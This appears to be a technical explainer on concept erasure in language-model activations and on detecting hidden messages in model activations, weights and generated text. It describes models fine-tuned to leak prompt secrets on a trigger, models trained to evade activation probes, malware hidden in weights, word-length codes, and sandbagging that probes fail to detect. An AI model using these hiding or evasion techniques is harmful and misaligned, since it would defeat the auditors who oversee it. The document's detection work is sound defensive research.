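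To prove the other direction, suppose the means differ. The best constant guess is a linear probe with all weights at zero. Under logistic loss, the slope of the average loss with respect to the weights at that point is proportional to the difference between a class's mean and the overall mean. Since that difference isn't zero, a small change in the weights lowers the loss, so the constant guess was not the best linear probe.

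Having equal means is the same as having zero covariance between every number in the activation and every class label. Many edits achieve this, and LEACE picks the one that changes the activations least in mean squared distance, among all edits that multiply by a matrix and add a constant vector:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the average activation. The matrix W whitens the activations, making them uncorrelated with equal variance in every direction. P keeps only the part of the whitened activation that correlates with the concept, which is a single direction if the concept has two values. W⁺ reverses the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from the original activation.

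For example, suppose an activation consists of two numbers, a and u. The number u has mean 0 and variance 1 and is unrelated to gender, while a equals u + 1 for women and u − 1 for men, who are equally common. Setting a to zero would give women and men the same mean activation, but the average squared change would be 2. The LEACE formula instead replaces a with u, so (3.5, 2.5) becomes (2.5, 2.5). The average squared change is only 1, because the method uses the correlation between the two numbers to work out how much of a came from gender.

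The eraser makes the means exactly equal only on the data used to fit it. On new data a difference remains, and He and colleagues estimate that its square, in whitened coordinates, is proportional to the number of dimensions divided by the number of fitting examples. A linear probe trained and tested on the fitting data will score at chance by construction, so its score is not evidence that the erasure worked.

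They demonstrated this with four image models and 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces. They measured each probe's area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that it scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. After LEACE, linear probes had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the fitting data and averaged 0.54 to 0.55 on new photographs, depending on the image model. Small neural networks averaged 0.86 to 0.90.

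### What equal means leave behind

Suppose one number in the activation follows a normal distribution with mean 0 in both of two equally common classes, but its standard deviation is 1 in class A and 2 in class B. A linear probe trained with logistic loss learns a weight of zero and is at chance. An auditor who ignores the sign can do better. The two distributions are equally dense where

e^(−x²/2) = ½ e^(−x²/8),

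which gives x² = (8/3) ln 2, or |x| ≈ 1.36. Assigning values closer to zero than this to class A is right for 83% of class A. Assigning the rest to class B is right for 50% of class B, so the overall accuracy is about 66%.

The theorem limits a probe's loss, not its accuracy. A linear rule that assigns only values above 1.36 to class B would be right 58% of the time, but ordinary training doesn't find it because the best linear probe under a convex loss is a constant. A trained linear probe that performs at chance therefore doesn't prove that every linear rule is useless.

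The next step is to remove differences in variance and covariance as well. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, subtract one class's covariance matrix from the other's, find the two directions in which the classes differ most, and delete those directions from every activation. Deleting three or more directions did not reduce leakage further and began to damage other information.

A concept can survive this too. The two variables in the earlier example of kurtosis have the same mean and variance, but one is always 1 or −1 and the other is always 0, 2 or −2. If two classes differed in this way, a probe that used absolute values would separate them perfectly.

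### What probes recovered from 13 language models

Avitan and colleagues tested how much of this matters in practice. They took activations from the middle layer of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, and erased three concepts: gender in biographies, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and the safety of a response. Each of the 39 combinations of model and concept had 12,000 examples, including 7,200 for training and 2,400 for testing. The test probe was a small neural network.

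For each concept they also chose a related property that the eraser should preserve, namely profession for gender, answer preference for sycophancy and helpfulness for safety. The table shows how far the test probe's accuracy exceeded the majority-class rate when erasure could lower accuracy on the preserved property by at most 3 percentage points:

| Eraser | Average excess | Combinations within the damage limit | Combinations at chance |
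|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE (equal means) | 18.6 points | 39 of 39 | 5 |
| LEACE and covariance matching | 8.9 points | 38 of 39 | 16 |
| LEACE, covariance matching and MANCE | 0.0 points | 37 of 39 | 32 |

"At chance" means within half a point of the majority-class rate. The averages leave out combinations in which the eraser exceeded the damage limit, so the full method's result excludes two cases that LEACE's includes. The average is also 0.0 partly because probes slightly above the majority-class rate cancel out those slightly below it. Elsewhere the paper gives the average absolute difference as 0.1 points.

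MANCE is an iterative nonlinear eraser. It trains a neural network to predict the concept, then calculates which small change to each activation would most affect the prediction. It keeps only the part of that change along directions in which similar natural activations vary, and moves the activation by at most a tenth of the average distance to its neighbours. It repeats this for 60 rounds and trains a new network every eight, because removing the most obvious signal can expose another. Without the restriction to natural directions, the same procedure left an average of 9.8 points and stayed within the damage limit in only 30 combinations.

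Covariance matching lowered probe accuracy much more for some concepts than for others. In Mistral-7B, a probe still detected sycophancy with 92.0% accuracy after LEACE, and covariance matching reduced this to the majority-class rate of 55.1%. For safety in the same model, it reduced the probe's accuracy only from 82.5% to 81.1%. An auditor therefore can't assume that the mean and covariance hold most of the information about a concept.

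### How far to trust a probe at chance

The near-zero result is for one kind of probe, a network with 128 hidden units trained for 200 steps. The network inside MANCE had 512 units and trained for 800 steps. An auditor should use probes at least as powerful as the eraser's own, and several different kinds. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that their figures, measured under a fixed protocol, do not guarantee that the concept is unrecoverable.

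They also reported the round of erasure with the smallest excess on the test data, which probably makes the iterative methods look slightly better than they are. Choosing the round on separate data would avoid this. With 2,400 test examples, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about one point, so there could be a leak of a point or two even when a single result is 0.0.

Accuracy can also miss a leak when one class is much more common. Suppose 10% of texts have the concept, and the activations identify a group in which 40% have it. "No" is still the best guess for every text, so the probe's accuracy stays at 90%, even though the activations contain a lot of information about the concept. AUROC or the probe's loss would reveal the leak.

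The damage figures have a similar limitation because they cover only the properties someone thought to test. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, suggest one way to compare many properties. For each property, they measure how much a probe improves on the loss of the best constant guess. The interference is the share of this improvement that disappears when LEACE erases another concept. If a profession probe improved the loss by 0.8 before gender was erased and by 0.6 afterwards, the interference would be 25%.

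The choice of probe also affects how much damage erasure appears to do. On chest X-rays, He and colleagues found that erasing whether the patient had a chest tube lowered the AUROC of a linear probe for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, by 0.176, but lowered that of a neural network by only 0.021. Much of the diagnostic information that LEACE seemed to destroy was still present in nonlinear form.

### Matching whole distributions

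Some erasers try to make the classes' entire distributions identical, which would defeat every probe. Saillenfest and Lemberger measure the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy. It starts from a similarity between activations,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The squared discrepancy is the average similarity within class A, plus the average within class B, minus twice the average between the classes. With this choice of k, it is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

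In the earlier example, a number is 1 or −1 for women and 3 or −3 for men. With σ = 1, the average similarity of two independent draws is 0.57 among women, 0.50 among men and 0.07 between a woman and a man. The squared discrepancy is therefore 0.57 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.07, or about 0.93, even though the two groups have equal means.

LEOPARD searches for a set of directions to delete that minimizes the discrepancy along the remaining ones. Deleting more directions removes more of the concept but also more of the other information. In practice the discrepancy never reaches zero, and a small remaining difference in means may be enough for a linear probe to detect the concept. A second version therefore applies a form of LEACE first.

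*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) describes Obliviator, a method based on the fact that two quantities are independent only if no function of one correlates with any function of the other. In the example above, the activation does not correlate with gender, but its square does. Obliviator adds up the squared strengths of such correlations over a very large family of smooth functions and trains a series of neural networks to reduce the total. Earlier methods computed a fixed set of nonlinear features and applied linear erasure to them. If an eraser equalised only the averages of x and x² between genders, a probe that used x⁴ could still detect gender.

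Akbari and colleagues measured leakage as the highest accuracy among several nonlinear probes, a stricter test than using a single network. On versions of the language model BERT that they fine-tuned for three tasks, probes scored 12 to 14 points above chance after erasure with the best competing methods, and at chance after erasure with Obliviator. Accuracy on the main task fell as erasure progressed, but it fell less for newer models such as Llama, perhaps because those models keep gender and profession more separate in their activations.

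Avitan and colleagues got worse results from Obliviator. When they allowed at most 5 points of damage to profession prediction, it did not bring gender prediction down to chance in any of the 13 models, while the full MANCE method did so in 12. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the damage limit, because Akbari and colleagues kept erasing until their probes were close to chance and then reported the damage. The MANCE paper's own evidence on Obliviator is also unclear. In one table, Obliviator stays within the 3-point limit in all 39 combinations, with an average excess of 4.0 points, and in another it stays within the limit in only 13, with no excess.

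### How much an eraser has to give up

Removing a concept completely also removes other information. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a bound that holds for any method. Let X be the original activation, Z the edited one and A the concept. If Z reveals nothing about A, then

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A),

where I(Z; X) is the information, in bits, that the edited activation retains about the original, and H(X | A) is the uncertainty about the original that remains when the concept is known. The reason is that whatever Z reveals about X consists of what it reveals about A, which is zero, plus what it reveals about X once A is known, which can't exceed H(X | A).

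If an activation can take eight equally likely values, four for each gender, it contains 3 bits. Perfect erasure can keep at most 2 of them. An eraser that kept 2.5 bits would leak at least 0.5 bits about gender. The paper assumes that there are finitely many possible activations and that each occurs with only one value of the concept. Real activations are continuous and may not determine the concept's value, so this calculation is hard to do for a real model. It also doesn't measure whether the lost information is the kind a user needs.

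Losses are harder to avoid when the concept is associated with the task. In the X-ray data of He and colleagues, 88% of images with a chest tube also showed pneumothorax, compared with 11% of images without a tube. A linear score that averages 1 for patients with pneumothorax and 0 for the others, whether or not they have a tube, would average 0.88 for patients with a tube and 0.11 for those without. This difference violates LEACE's condition. A linear score that satisfies the condition must either stop predicting pneumothorax or depend on the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

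A dataset can pass an ordinary audit after a concept is erased from it and still leak that concept. The diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886. After LEACE, probes given only the edited vectors reached 0.804, so the vectors appeared to add nothing to the diagnosis. But among patients with the same diagnosis, where the diagnosis is no help, probes reached 0.771, compared with 0.870 before erasure.

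Even perfect global erasure can leave a concept recoverable by someone who knows the task label. Suppose the task label and the concept are independent fair coin flips, and the edited activation records only whether they match. The activation is then independent of the concept, so no probe can beat chance using the activation alone, but the activation and the task label together determine the concept exactly.

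He and colleagues therefore propose equalising the means separately within each diagnosis. On the X-rays, this reduced the drop in the linear pneumothorax probe's AUROC from 0.176 to 0.042. It did not stop nonlinear probes, which still reached 0.767 among patients with the same diagnosis. These experiments used image models, but the mathematics applies equally to language models. An auditor working with biographies should test for gender within each profession as well as across the whole dataset.

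### When a successful probe is misleading

A probe that beats the majority-class rate on new data shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but not that the model computed the concept or uses it. If an activation preserves every word of the text, a powerful probe can learn to recognise the concept from the words. This is still a privacy leak, but a researcher who erased the concept to study the model's behaviour needs to know whether the model itself computed or used it.

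Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. Their probes read parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can succeed at this only by identifying each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

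| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The large network gained 0.1 points on the real task but was far better at memorising, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo itself distinguishes nouns from verbs. Reducing the network to 10 hidden units barely lowered its accuracy on the real task. Dropout, the usual way to regularise such networks, did not reliably improve selectivity.

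*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that a probe's success on the control task need not come from the probe alone, because each random label is tied to a word and the activations contain the word's identity. The paper's own probe, which gets its answers by prompting a language model, scored 74.48% on a similar control task. It would have ranked as the least selective probe tested, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

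Control tasks are still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes them as a baseline for probes. A good control reproduces the specific shortcut the auditor suspects. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether inserting an activation from a chain of thought into another run would succeed. Activations from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by learning position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on real labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes beat the controls in all 50 cases, with an average AUROC lead of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

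Auditors can also use shuffled labels to measure chance variation in a dataset from which a concept has been erased. He et al. used them to estimate how high an AUROC their probes could reach with no real signal. On the X-rays, they counted only scores above 0.578 as leakage within a diagnosis. On the much larger set of face photographs, the threshold was 0.523.

A probe can also score misleadingly well because the text reveals the behaviour. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, from 2026, tested probes meant to detect sycophancy, bias and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. In some inputs, the system prompt or the chain of thought stated the behaviour outright. Filtering out those tokens lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. The researchers also trained models to show bias or sandbagging without mentioning it. On these models, probes reached an AUROC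 of only 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the unfiltered tests.

A probe may detect gender only because the text contains words like "she" and "her". An auditor can check for this by training a classifier on the text alone. If the classifier predicts gender as well as the probe does, the probe's score is little evidence of what the model inferred. Even after a concept is erased from one activation, a later layer can recover it from the activations of other tokens, such as "she" and "her". The LEACE paper therefore also describes a procedure that erases the concept at every layer in turn.

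### Could an auditor count co-occurring activation values?

A covariance summarises how two dimensions vary together, so covariance matching already captures a little of what co-occurrence matrices capture in images. The fuller tests below are a proposal, not an established method.

Counting across the dimensions of one activation is the least promising version. The order of the dimensions is arbitrary, so an auditor would have to consider every pair. An activation with 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million pairs. Sorting each number into five ranges gives each pair a table of 25 cells, or about 210 million cells in total. Even if the concept were completely removed, comparing the two classes at three standard errors would flag more than half a million cells by chance.

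Checking pairs of numbers can also miss the pattern. For example, three numbers could each be 1 or −1, with a product of 1 in class A and −1 in class B, and all allowed combinations equally likely. Every table for one or two of these numbers is the same in both classes, so only a table for all three shows the difference. There are about 11.4 billion sets of three numbers.

Layers and tokens have a natural order, which makes them closer to pixels. An auditor could follow one direction in the residual stream from layer to layer and count sequences of increases and decreases. A version for tokens might work like this:

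1. Choose a few directions, such as those a linear probe relied on before the erasure.
2. At each token, take the activation's value along a direction and subtract a prediction based on the previous tokens. This is the counterpart of a noise residual in an image.
3. Sort the results into five ranges and count every sequence of three consecutive tokens, which gives a table of 125 cells for each direction.
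4. Train a classifier to tell the tables of texts with the concept from those of texts without it, and test it on new texts.

Probing several activations together could find information that no single activation contains. For example, the values at two neighbouring tokens might have the same sign in one class and opposite signs in the other, with both signs equally common at each token in each class. A probe that reads one activation at a time would then do no better than chance at telling the classes apart.

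The test would need a lot of data. With 125 cells, an average cell holds 0.8% of the sequences. To detect a rise to 0.88% in one class at three standard errors, the auditor needs about 220,000 independent sequences per class. A text of 200 tokens contains 198 sequences, so the auditor needs at least 1,100 texts per class, and more in practice because neighbouring sequences overlap. Longer sequences soon become impractical, since five tokens give 3,125 cells. Avitan and colleagues found a similar limit. Their directions of differing covariance were stable with about 7,000 examples, but higher-order statistics were not.

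A neural network that reads several consecutive activations could learn the same patterns without tables of counts, as networks now do for images. Counting would be worthwhile only if it needed fewer examples or made the leak easier to locate. A sensible first experiment would hide a known bit in the signs of activations at pairs of neighbouring tokens and compare how many texts each method needs to find it.

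## Checking a model for a planted secret in its activations or weights

A bank runs a downloaded language model on its own computers to keep its prompts confidential. But someone has fine-tuned the model to hide secrets in ordinary-looking answers, one bit per token, as in the attack described earlier. A marker in the prompt, such as "secret: abcd", triggers the leak. The bank's auditor can record the model's activations but doesn't know how the model encodes the secrets.

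Because the secret is in the prompt, some trace of it in the activations is normal, whereas any trace of a concept after concept erasure is a failure. The auditor has to determine whether the activations contain more of the secret than an honest model would need to write the same kind of answer.

### Why comparing outputs is not enough

Text steganalysis usually compares a suspect model's output with normal output. Common measures are relative entropy and perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between. Harmless fine-tuning changes both measures, and Westphal and colleagues calculated how small a further change a hidden message needs to cause.

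Suppose the original model gives token A a probability of 50%, token B 30% and all other tokens 20% combined. It would normally write A, but the code requires B. The attacker only has to make B as likely as A. The smallest change that does this sets both probabilities to their geometric mean, √(0.5 × 0.3) = 0.387, then divides all the probabilities by their new total, 0.975. A and B end up at 39.7% each and the others at 20.5% combined. The relative entropy between the new and old probabilities is log₂(1/0.975), or about 0.04 bits.

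If the code divides the vocabulary into n equally likely groups, the original choice is already in the right group 1/n of the time, so the average penalty is (n − 1)/n times this figure. For one bit per token, n is 2 and the penalty is about 0.02 bits. The paper also applies the example to 1,024 groups, or ten bits per token, and gets almost 0.04 bits. The true penalty would be higher, because that calculation assumes the required token is always the second most likely, which can be true for only one of the 1,024 groups.

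When the fine-tuned model predicts the original model's choices, the lowest possible perplexity is 2^((n − 1)/n), where n is the number of groups. This is 1.41 for two groups and never exceeds 2.

Both results are lower limits, so they describe what a very careful attacker might achieve. The two measures rose further in the models that Westphal and colleagues trained, but mostly stayed within the range that heavy fine-tuning produces. One group, made by retraining all the weights of Ministral 8B, wrote noticeably less coherent text. An auditor who finds a moderate shift learns only that someone has fine-tuned the model, which the bank may already have known.

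### Reconstructing the secret from activations

The detector that Westphal and colleagues propose relies on secrets that the auditor makes up:

1. Write 1,000 prompts, each with a simple instruction and a different random four-letter secret.
2. Let the suspect model write 32 tokens in response to each prompt, and record its activations at four evenly spaced layers.
3. At each layer, train a probe on 800 of the answers to predict the secret, and test it on the other 200.
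4. Do the same with the original model and compare the scores.

The instructions differed in style from those in the attacker's training data, which makes the test more realistic. But the prompts presented the secret in the format the attacker had used. A real auditor may not know which words trigger the leak and would have to try many formats.

An auditor who has worked out the code can train 32 linear classifiers, one for each bit. Otherwise, the probe predicts the secret itself. Its target φ(S) combines the vectors that the model stores for the four letters, compressed to 128 numbers. Its input x combines the activations at all 32 tokens, compressed to at most 256 numbers. Ridge regression then finds the matrix W that minimises

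Σ ‖φ(S) − Wx‖² + α‖W‖².

The first term is the prediction error, and the second penalises large weights, which helps prevent overfitting with only 800 examples. The score is the cosine similarity between the prediction and φ(S), which is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

The suspect and original models gave similar results in the early and middle layers. At the final layer, the bit classifiers were 95% to 100% accurate on most of the fine-tuned models and about 60% accurate on the originals. The paper's headline figure is an accuracy gain of up to 33% over the original model.

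A large gap at the final layer is expected, because the last layers prepare the next token, and in the fine-tuned model that token has to encode a bit of the secret. This also makes the bit classifiers' success less impressive, since they may only be detecting which token the model is about to output.

Westphal and colleagues therefore trained more models to scramble the 32 bits with a mask that depends on the secret, which made the secret much harder to recover from the text. The bit classifiers then gave a clear signal in only three of eight cases, but ridge regression did better. With one masked code, its cosine similarity rose from 0.34 for the original Llama 8B to 0.42 and 0.49 for two fine-tuned versions. For Ministral 8B, it rose from 0.25 to 0.51 when the attacker trained only a small set of added weights, but fell to 0.22 when the attacker retrained all of the model's weights.

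The signal also persisted when ordinary instructions made up a quarter of the training data. The bit classifiers were at least 96% accurate in 15 of 16 such models, and ridge regression beat the original model in all 16.

The comparison with the original model serves the same purpose as a control task for a probe, because it shows how much of the secret any model's activations would reveal. It doesn't show that the fine-tuning was malicious, since a model harmlessly trained to repeat booking references from its prompts might also score higher than the original. A copy of the original fine-tuned on harmless data of that kind would again be the stricter comparison.

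### A yes-or-no test on five models

*Now You (Still) See Me* (Westphal, Douglas and colleagues, June 2026) turned the comparison into a test with a fixed threshold and tried it on five models of 8 or 14 billion parameters. The secrets were again 32 bits long but could include digits and punctuation, which allows about 81 million secrets instead of 457,000. The fine-tuned models encoded about 97% of the bits correctly. If errors were independent, they would get all 32 bits of a secret right 38% of the time. The actual rates ranged from 37.5% to 61.5%.

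The researchers used two kinds of probe, ridge regression and a two-layer neural network with 256 hidden units. They repeatedly trained each probe on the unmodified base model and set the threshold at the score that the base model exceeded 5% of the time. The test flags a suspect model only if its score is above the threshold at every tracked layer. By default, the tracked layers are a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model and at the end.

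Requiring every layer to exceed its threshold keeps the false alarm rate on the base model to at most 5%. If exceeding the threshold at any one of four layers were enough, and the layers varied independently, the rate would be about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴). An auditor who runs both probes and accepts a flag from either could have a rate of up to 10%. These figures describe repeated tests of the base model, and the rate for harmlessly fine-tuned models could be higher.

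| Fine-tuned model | Secrets transmitted intact | Ridge regression | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 40.0% | flagged | flagged |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5% | flagged | missed |
| Ministral 8B | 61.5% | flagged | flagged |
| Qwen3 14B | 51.5% | missed | flagged |
| Phi-4 14B | 37.5% | flagged | flagged |

The two probes caught all five models between them, but neither caught all five alone. A neural network can find patterns that ridge regression cannot represent, but it has more weights to fit with the same examples, so it can do worse on a simple linear pattern. The strict rule probably also contributed to the misses, since a low score at one layer is enough to clear a model. The gap between the fine-tuned and base models was particularly large at the last tracked layer, so testing only that layer might miss fewer leaks.

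### Information that exists only in a combination

Models can also be trained to leak the secret without such probes detecting it. Westphal and colleagues trained five models this way, and both probes missed the secret in all five. Widening the two-layer network usually didn't help, although a very wide one did detect the secret in Phi-4.

Replacing the varied test prompts with a single template, "Can you help me [DO] my [THING]?", worked much better. Only the words in the brackets changed from prompt to prompt. With these prompts, both probes again separated all five models from their base models.

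A small example with parity shows why this can work. Let s be one bit of the secret, and let w be a bit that depends on the wording of the prompt, say 0 for a question and 1 for a command. Suppose the activation contains only their parity, which is 0 if s and w are equal and 1 if they differ:

| Secret bit s | Wording bit w | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

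If half the prompts are questions and half are commands, the parity alone contains no information about s, but the parity and the wording together determine it, as in the earlier case of the two coin flips. Information theorists call this synergy. If every prompt is a question, w is always 0 and the parity equals s. If every prompt is a command, the parity is always the opposite of s, which a probe can learn just as easily.

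A two-layer network given both bits as inputs could learn this rule even from mixed prompts. But real wording varies in many ways at once, and the parity of many bits looks random unless you account for all of them. To learn such a rule, a probe would need far more examples than a 2,000-prompt test provides.

In the same example, if a share r of the prompts follow the template and are therefore all questions, and the rest are an even mixture, a probe that reads the parity is right (1 + r)/2 of the time. That is 62.5% when a quarter of the prompts follow the template, 75% when half do and 100% when all do. Westphal and colleagues replaced varied prompts with template prompts in steps of 250 until all 2,000 followed the template, and the probes' scores rose in a similar way. The models still transmitted 52% to 77% of secrets intact under the template.

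A theorem in the paper makes the argument more general. It divides the activation into a part N that depends only on the wording and a part A that contains everything else. If C is the content of the answer, then

I(S; A | C) ≥ H(S | C) − H(N | A, C) − δ.

The left side is the information that A contains about the secret S once the content is known. H(S | C) is the uncertainty about the secret before looking at the activation, H(N | A, C) is how much the wording part can still vary, and δ is the uncertainty that remains after decoding the text. A secret of four random printable characters has 26.3 bits of uncertainty. If the wording part can vary by at most 10 bits and decoding leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, A must contain at least 15.3 bits about the secret.

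Fixing the template reduces H(N | A, C), so more of the secret has to show up in A. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a simple probe can recover it, and nobody can divide a real activation neatly into A and N. The evidence that simple probes can do this comes from the experiments on the five models.

When the researchers narrowed the prompts until only the secret varied, even the base models' activations revealed a lot about it, because nothing else was changing them. An auditor therefore has to run the base model on exactly the same prompts. The results come from one kind of attack, and an attacker who expects template prompts might find a way to evade them too. Both versions of the test need access to the model's activations.

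### Payloads in the weights

A model file can also carry a payload unrelated to the model's answers. An attacker can hide malware in the low-order bits of the weights for another program to extract later. An auditor can search for it without running the model. Image steganalysis methods apply more directly to weights than to activations, because the bits of a stored number, like those of a pixel, have a fixed order of importance.

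The usual 32-bit format stores a weight as one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits, called the mantissa. Its value is

(−1)^s × 2^(E − 127) × (1 + f),

where s is the sign bit, E the exponent and f the fraction. For example, 0.15625 is 2⁻³ × 1.25. Overwriting the lowest X bits of the mantissa changes a weight by less than 2^(X − 23) of its size. Gilkarov and Dubin (2024), in *Model X-Ray*, measured how this affects the accuracy of image-recognition networks:

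| Bits overwritten in each weight | Upper limit on the change | MobileNetV2 accuracy | ResNet50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 71% | 74% |
| 8 | 0.003% | 71% | 74% |
| 16 | 0.8% | 70% | 74% |
| 20 | 12.5% | 29% | 70% |
| 22 | 50% | 0% | 11% |

An attacker can therefore hide 50 megabytes of data in a 100-megabyte model file with almost no loss of accuracy. EvilModel, an earlier method described in *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023), overwrote entire weights that had little effect on the output. It hid 36.9 megabytes of malware in one model and reduced its accuracy by about 1%.

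Counting the ones at a given bit position across a model's weights can expose some payloads. Suppose that, at one position in the mantissa, 49% of a clean model's 10 million weights have a 1. An encrypted payload has ones half the time, so overwriting 5% of the bits at that position raises the share by 0.05 percentage points. Chance variation has a standard deviation of 0.016 points, so the auditor could detect about 60 kilobytes of hidden data. The test requires a precise estimate of the share in clean models, and it fails at positions where clean bits are already split evenly. The easiest case is a model converted from a 16-bit format to 32 bits. The added mantissa bits should all be zero, so a payload written there is obvious.

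In the first study of detectors for payloads hidden in model weights, *Steganalysis of AI Models LSB Attacks*, Gilkarov and Dubin (2023) found that the detectors were reliable only for large payloads. They trained classifiers on the weights of thousands of small image networks. The best classifier was at least 99% accurate when the attacker had overwritten 19 or more bits per weight, but less than 50% accurate at 16 or fewer. With very small payloads, one classifier's accuracy fell to about 10%.

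An accuracy of 10% is much worse than guessing and suggests a flaw in the test. If the researchers randomly assigned 80% of the files to training and 20% to testing, about 80% of the test files would have a nearly identical counterpart in the training data with the opposite label. A classifier that recognised the counterpart would get those files wrong and guess on the rest, getting about half of them right, for an overall accuracy of about 10%. Keeping each file and its altered copy in the same set, as Pevný and colleagues did with images, would prevent this.

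In *Model X-Ray*, Gilkarov and Dubin turned each model into a picture. They split every 32-bit weight into four bytes and used each byte as a grey level from 0 to 255. The first bytes of all the weights fill one quarter of the picture, the second bytes another, and so on. They shrank the pictures to 256 by 256 pixels and trained SRNet, the image steganalysis network, on three clean models and three with payloads. They tested it on network designs that were not in the training data.

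On small networks of designs it had not seen, SRNet made no errors when the payload took up at least six bits per weight (19% of the file). With two bits, it was right only about 60% of the time. On larger networks, it was right at least 70% of the time with six or more bits, and always right with 16 or more.

This is impressive for a detector trained on six files, but the test covered only five small designs, far too few to measure a low false-alarm rate. The payload was ordinary malware, repeated until it filled the available space. SRNet may have learned to recognise patterns in the malware itself, which encryption would remove.

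Both studies used image networks with 32-bit weights, while language models often store each weight in 16 bits or fewer. Smaller formats leave less room for a payload. For example, one common 16-bit format has only ten mantissa bits. Detectors would still need testing on these smaller formats.

Auditors can also remove a payload without detecting it. *Disarming Steganography Attacks Inside Neural Network Models* (Dubin, 2023) takes this approach. If an attacker can overwrite the lowest 16 bits of each weight without harming the model, the recipient can also replace them with random bits or store the weights at lower precision. This destroys anything written only in those bits. Some hiding methods spread the payload more widely and add error correction, which can help it survive.

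Known malicious models often use cruder methods. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) describes a scan of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, that found 41 confirmed malicious models. One was presented as a language model that needs about 300 megabytes of weights, but its weight file was only 10.2 kilobytes and contained code that ran when a user loaded it. People had downloaded the model 108 times in three days, and none of the site's scanners had flagged it.

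## Checking generated text for a hidden message

The tests on activations and weights require access to the model itself. An auditor who has only the model's text must look for a trace in the wording. Suppose a model has written "Tomorrow will be" and is choosing between four next words. Sender and recipient give each word a string of bits, shorter for likelier words, by a standard method called Huffman coding:

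| Next word | Model's probability | Bits | Frequency in text with a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| mild | 40% | 0 | 50% |
| cold | 30% | 10 | 25% |
| wet | 20% | 110 | 12.5% |
| grey | 10% | 111 | 12.5% |

If the message continues 1, 1, 0, the sender's program writes "wet" and moves on to the next word, which has its own table. The recipient runs the same model on the same prompt, gets the same tables and recovers the bits. This choice of word carries 1.75 bits on average. Some methods carry far more per word, and *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025) describes one that hides a message in a text no longer than the message itself.

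The bits of an encrypted message look like coin flips, so the program hiding them writes "mild" half the time, although the model would choose it only 40% of the time. A detector has to find such differences, which Cachin measures by relative entropy. This one is about 0.054 bits. If every word involved the same choice, the total would be 3.4 bits for a 64-word text and 13.7 bits for a 256-word text. A detector without false alarms would have to miss at least 9% of the shorter texts, but for the longer ones this minimum falls below 0.01%. To approach these limits, an auditor would need to know the model, the prompt and the sampling settings.

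### Searching for characters, words and patterns

The easiest test to run looks for characters that take up no space on the screen. One such character can stand for 0 and another for 1. In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) hid eight bits this way in each of 160 answers. A simple scan found all 160 messages and flagged none of the original answers. Deleting the characters destroys the message without changing the visible text.

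For messages hidden in the wording, the closest counterpart to an image's co-occurrence matrix is a table of counts for n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. The table is almost empty, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion pairs and a 256-word text contains only 255. The counts also depend heavily on the topic, so the auditor needs cover texts on the same subject. A sender can keep the simplest counts unchanged, much as OutGuess preserved the histogram. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) lists several synonym codes that preserve word frequencies.

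*Steganography Beyond Space-Time with Chain of Multimodal AI* (2025) plots word frequencies in cover and stego texts, ordered from the most common word to the least. The curves are similar, but this is weak evidence that the messages are undetectable. The curves don't show which words have which frequencies, so they could stay the same even if a code had replaced many of the words.

Other tests look for a particular pattern. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) had three models hide short messages in 7,200 ordinary answers. One instruction was to convert the message to binary, but it did not specify how the bits should appear in the text. In 158 answers, the models encoded the bits in word lengths, using odd for 1 and even for 0. For example, eight words of 4, 3, 5, 3, 4, 4, 3 and 5 letters give 01110011, the code for "s".

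The researchers' first checks looked for literal zeros and ones and missed these messages. Six more checks, for patterns in word lengths and first letters, found messages in 706 answers. Gemini-3.5-Flash wrote 675 of them, Claude-Haiku-4.5 wrote 23 and GPT-5.4-mini wrote 8. A check based on patterns in one model's text may therefore find little in another model's text.

These checks were easier because the program was given the message and only had to confirm it. An auditor who doesn't know the message can test whether the decoded bits form readable text, provided the message wasn't encrypted. Eight random bits form a lower-case letter about 10% of the time, so five such letters in a row would occur by chance about once in 90,000 tries. Finding five in a row is good evidence of a message, unless the auditor has tried thousands of patterns and starting points.

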